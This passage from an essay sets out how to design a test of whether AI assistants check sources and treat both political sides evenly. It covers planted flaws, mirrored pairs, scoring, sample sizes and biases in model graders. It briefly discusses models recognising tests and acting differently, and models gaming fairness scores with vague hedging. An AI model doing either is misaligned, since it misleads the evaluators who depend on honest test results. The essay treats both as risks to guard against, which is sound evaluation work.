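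Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suspect that the scoring may be part of the cause. It counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of it, so "Three studies found fewer failures and five found no clear change" can score well as a single claim. If the system splits the sentence in two, each half may count as contradicted by the other group of studies. A careful summary that attributes each finding could then score worse than a vague one.

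In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested news summaries instead. They collected 742 articles about 181 events, each covered by left, centre and right publishers, and had 13 open models summarize them. One of their five measures compares how much space each political leaning gets in the summary. Another compares the summary's mix of leanings with that of the articles. The other three measure how neutral the summary's tone is, what share of the people and organizations in the articles appear in the summary, and whether the summary keeps the articles' attitude towards them.

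When the models received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, only 4 to 22 percent of the content of their summaries was labelled centrist, instead of a third. The largest Gemma model's summaries leaned right (66 percent) and the smallest Qwen model's leaned left (54 percent). However, another model assigned these labels, and the researchers did not check them against human judgement. If that model seldom labels centrist writing as centrist, every summarizer would look polarized.

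The experiment with fairer prompts is more useful for designing a test. Telling models to be fair improved some measures for some models, but summaries from all three model families mentioned fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. Testers who measured only balance would have missed this loss.

### Equally polished and equally wrong

Suppose testers ask an assistant for the case against stricter AI rules and then for the case in favour. It writes, "A study for the European Commission shows that the AI Act will cost Europe €31 billion," and, "A survey of thousands of AI researchers shows that experts put the risk of human extinction at 10 percent." The first answer applies the cost of high-risk systems to all AI, and the second omits that the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment. The pair would still pass a test of whether the answers are similarly helpful,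 since a grader could reasonably say they are when each has a striking number and a respectable source.

If the assistant corrected only the first answer, to a range of about €1 billion to €2.4 billion, it would be more accurate, but the pair might fail because one case would now be less persuasive than the other.

Anthropic's grading instructions mention accuracy for explanations and analysis. For arguments, Anthropic tells the grader to look for "reputable statistics" and expert testimony, which a response can easily supply by appealing to prestige. The published description doesn't mention giving the grader any sources, and without them the grader can judge a statistic only from memory.

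A test for the aide's assistant has to compare claims with sources and also compare political sides. VeriCite and SmoothScore, described earlier, do only the first.

### Building a better test

Testers could build one in five steps:

1. Collect passages from real advocacy writing and the full text of every source they cite.
2. Plant one flaw in some passages and leave the others sound.
3. Match each passage with one that favours the other side.
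4. Gather the body of evidence on each question.
5. Have experts from both sides agree on the correct answers.

Testers who plant the flaws themselves know the correct answers, which they rarely do with real advocacy writing. The flaws should be the three described at the start: selective citation, appeals to prestige and out-of-scope extrapolation. For each flaw, some sound passages should look as if they contain it. If every passage that names a university is flawed, an assistant can score well by objecting whenever a university is named. Some sound passages should therefore name the university and also describe the study's methods. Others should cite only studies that agree, on a question where all the comparable studies agree.

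The two trials of programmers described earlier make a good mirrored pair.

| | For an AI sceptic | For an AI optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Source | METR's trial of experienced developers | The 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot |
| Sound passage | "In early 2025, AI tools slowed 16 developers by 19 percent on projects they knew well." | "With Copilot, programmers wrote one simple web server 56 percent faster." |
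| Flawed passage | "AI makes programmers 19 percent slower." | "AI makes programmers 56 percent faster." |

No two real studies match exactly. METR's developers did real work, while the Copilot trial used an exercise, so the optimist arguably extrapolates further. Testers can therefore add pairs of invented studies that are identical except for the direction of the result. They can also present the same passage twice, attributed once to an industry association and once to a campaign group. If the assistant objects to only one version, either the attribution or chance caused the difference, and repeated runs would show which.

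The body of evidence matters most when testing for selective citation. For a passage on entry-level jobs, the evidence file would include the Stanford and Danish studies in their current and older versions, the national survey data and some irrelevant papers. Testers could then make two versions of the passage, one without the Danish study and one without the Stanford study. They should run the test once with the file supplied and once with the assistant searching for itself. An assistant that does well with the file and badly without it has a retrieval problem, which OpenAI's test would not detect.

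The experts can disagree about policy as long as they agree on whether a passage matches its source, which other studies are comparable, and what a reader needs to know about scope. They should judge these separately before conferring or seeing any of the assistant's answers. Including experts from both sides makes the result harder to dismiss. For example, Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. That finding is more persuasive than the same complaint from Republicans alone.

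Where experts disagree about a passage, testers should report it separately, with the number from each side, because dropping disputed passages would remove the hardest cases. Answer keys also contain mistakes. When Liu, Halfaker and colleagues examined 50 apparent errors in their labelling test, 28 came from mistakes in the original labels. Testers should recheck the key where the assistant disagrees with it, and also recheck a sample where the two agree. If they recheck only the disagreements, every correction will raise the assistant's score.

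### Scoring the answers

Each passage can contribute to several scores, and testers should calculate each one separately for the two sides.

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Detection | Flawed passages in which the assistant identified the flaw ÷ all flawed passages |
| False alarms | Sound passages that the assistant called flawed ÷ all sound passages |
| Accuracy of scope | Findings reported with the conditions that the key requires ÷ all findings reported |
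| Omitted evidence | Important findings in the key that the summary leaves out ÷ all important findings in the key |
| Difference between sides | Any of these scores for one side − the same score for the other |

A high detection rate means little on its own, because an assistant that calls every passage flawed will catch every flaw. The models that reported fallacies in true health claims had this problem. The table shows how four imaginary assistants would do on a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound passages from each side, A and B.

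| Assistant | Flaws caught (A / B) | Sound passages flagged (A / B) | Caught minus flagged (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Better at checking side A | 80 / 68 | 10 / 10 | 70 / 58 |
| Quicker to object to side A | 80 / 68 | 22 / 10 | 58 / 58 |

The assistants in the first two rows treat the sides identically but are useless, so a gap of zero doesn't show that an assistant is any good. Those in the last two rows have the same detection scores but different faults, which can be told apart only by the false alarms. One is worse at recognizing side B's flaws, perhaps because it knows less about the subjects side B writes about. The other can tell flawed passages from sound ones about equally well on both sides, but it needs less reason to object to side A.

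Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance in practice, because flawed citations are probably less common there than in the test. Suppose an assistant catches 80 percent of flawed citations, wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones, and checks 1,000 citations, of which 100 are flawed. It would raise 80 correct objections and 90 mistaken ones. In a test where half the citations are flawed, 89 percent of the same assistant's objections would be correct.

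### How many passages the test needs

An assistant that catches 80 of 100 flaws on side A and 68 of 100 on side B has a gap of 12 points. Some of that could be chance. If the passages are independent, the margin of error for a 95 percent interval is:

margin = 1.96 × √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ 100] = 12 points

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about 0 to 24 points. A user can't tell from this whether the assistant is nearly fair or badly biased.

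To cut the margin to 5 points, testers would need about 580 flawed passages from each side:

number per side = 1.96² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 580

Mirrored pairs reduce this number, because some flaws are hard to spot whichever side they favour, and comparing partners removes that source of variation. Suppose that of 100 pairs, the assistant catches both flaws in 62, only side A's in 18, only side B's in 6 and neither in 14. The totals are still 80 and 68, but the margin becomes:

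margin = 1.96 × √[(0.18 + 0.06 − 0.12²) ÷ 100] = 9.3 points

The interval now runs from about 3 to 21 points, so the assistant probably treats the sides differently. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 350 pairs. How much pairing reduces the sample needed depends on how closely the partners match, and badly matched pairs barely reduce it.

A small test makes it easy for a developer to report "no significant difference between the sides." With 20 flawed passages a side, the margin of error in this example would be about 27 points, so even a gap of 25 points would not count as significant. Testers should decide in advance the largest gap they will tolerate, and pass an assistant only if the measured gap plus the margin of error is within that limit. If they tolerate up to 10 points and the margin is 5, the measured gap must be 5 points or less.

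Testers should also choose the main comparison in advance. Four scores for each of three kinds of flaw make 12 comparisons. If these were independent, a perfectly fair assistant would have a 46 percent chance of showing at least one statistically significant gap at the 5 percent level. A critic or developer could then publish only the comparison that suited them.

### Biased graders

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied the errors model graders make in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models each summarized 200 science articles from The Guardian. Four graders, one of which had also written summaries, then chose the better of two summaries of the same article.

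The longer summary won 74 percent of the time, although winners were only about 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held all summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the figure fell to 57 percent.

When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries and asked again, graders that had to choose a winner reversed their decision on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the grader and the layout of the prompt. They usually chose whichever summary was next to the article.

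Letting graders answer "equal" did not reliably help by itself. It worked best when graders also had to write an analysis of each summary, criterion by criterion, before choosing. Together, the two measures cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent, compared with judging each criterion without either measure. But graders then answered "equal" in both orders on 51 to 67 percent of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29 percent.

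Choosing "equal" when unsure suits a contest between two summaries, but in a score like Anthropic's, where "similarly helpful" is a pass, it could make models look fairer than they are. Zarei and colleagues also measured only whether graders were consistent, not whether people would agree with them.

Testers can reduce the effects of answer length and order by having the grader check one answer at a time against the key, rather than asking for a preference. They can ask specific questions such as "Does the answer say that the trial covered 16 developers?" The grader should not see which company made the assistant.

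People should still score a random sample from each side, because grading errors can create a gap between the sides. Suppose an assistant catches 80 of 100 flaws on each side, but the grader marks as correct 95 percent of its correct answers about side A and only 85 percent of those about side B. The reported scores would be 76 and 68, an 8-point gap even though the assistant did equally well on both sides.

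### Remembered and recognized tests

The test may already be in a model's training data. Anthropic has published the prompts, and articles pointing out the mistake in "95 percent of AI pilots fail" are easy to find online. An assistant could object to that claim from memory yet be unable to find the same mistake in a new report. Planting a new flaw in an old passage helps only partly, because a model that has memorized the original may detect the change without opening the source.

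Zarei and colleagues reduced this risk by using articles published after their models' training data ended. Claude Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026, so testers would need reports published after that. They should also keep some passages private and write new ones for each round. If an assistant does much better on the public passages than on equally hard private ones, it has probably learned the public passages.

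A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, even if the test is new to it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often distinguish tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so. He agrees with Anthropic that this has not distorted the results much so far, but expects later models to get better at recognizing tests. A model might take special care with a short political passage followed by "Is this claim supported?", but repeat the same claim without comment when asked for an ordinary summary.

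Testers can make the test resemble ordinary work by putting two or three flawed citations in a 40-page report and asking for a one-page briefing, without mentioning errors or bias. They can also score a sample of real summaries, with the users' permission, as OpenAI did with its traffic. If the assistant catches a much smaller share of the flaws in real use than in the test, the test score is a poor guide to everyday performance.

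### When one side misuses research more

The two sides may not be equally careful. In the tobacco study described earlier, opponents of regulation relied more on sources with conflicts of interest. If a dispute over AI is similar, an accurate assistant will criticize one side more often. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies that found that models focused on accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side.

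Suppose 300 of 1,000 citations from one side are flawed, and 150 of 1,000 from the other. An assistant that catches 80 percent of flawed citations and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones on both sides will object to 310 citations from the first side and 205 from the second. Requiring it to object equally often to both sides would force it to overlook real flaws or invent new ones.

The test plants the same number of flaws in passages from each side and compares how often the assistant catches them and how often it raises false alarms, instead of counting its objections. An assistant that judges by reputation, flagging industry reports because it has learned that they are often misleading, will raise too many false alarms on the sound industry passages. The flaws have to be equally hard to find on both sides, so experts should rate their difficulty without knowing how the assistant did.

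### Training to the score

A test score becomes less informative once developers train a model to do well on the test. The easiest way to score well on fairness may be to commit to nothing, as GPT-5's treatment of Llama 4's vague answers shows. The score for acknowledging opposing perspectives could have a similar problem. Anthropic presents it as a good sign that Opus 4.8 acknowledges them in political discussions much more often than Opus 4.7, but adding "however, some disagree" to a well-established finding would raise the score and create false balance.

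A model taking the proposed test could write "the claim may go beyond the evidence" under every passage. Testers should give no credit for this. They should count a detection only if the answer identifies the particular flaw and points to the part of the source that reveals it. Including sound passages also lets testers penalize routine doubt, since a model that doubts every passage would be wrong about all the sound ones.

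Testers can check for blandness more directly by giving the summaries to people who haven't read the reports and asking them factual questions. For the invented audit bill, testers might ask how many of the eight studies found fewer failures, and what the auditors in those studies could do that most of the others couldn't. Only readers of the better summary could answer, because the one that began "Experts are divided" includes neither fact.

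Someone other than the developer should also test the assistant, and the developer should not see all the test passages. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was working with three outside organizations on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. For policy summaries, an outside group could keep some passages private and publish separate results for each side of the debate, while developers train on the public passages. If training raises the score on the public passages but not on the private ones, the model has learned the public passages without getting better at summarizing new ones.
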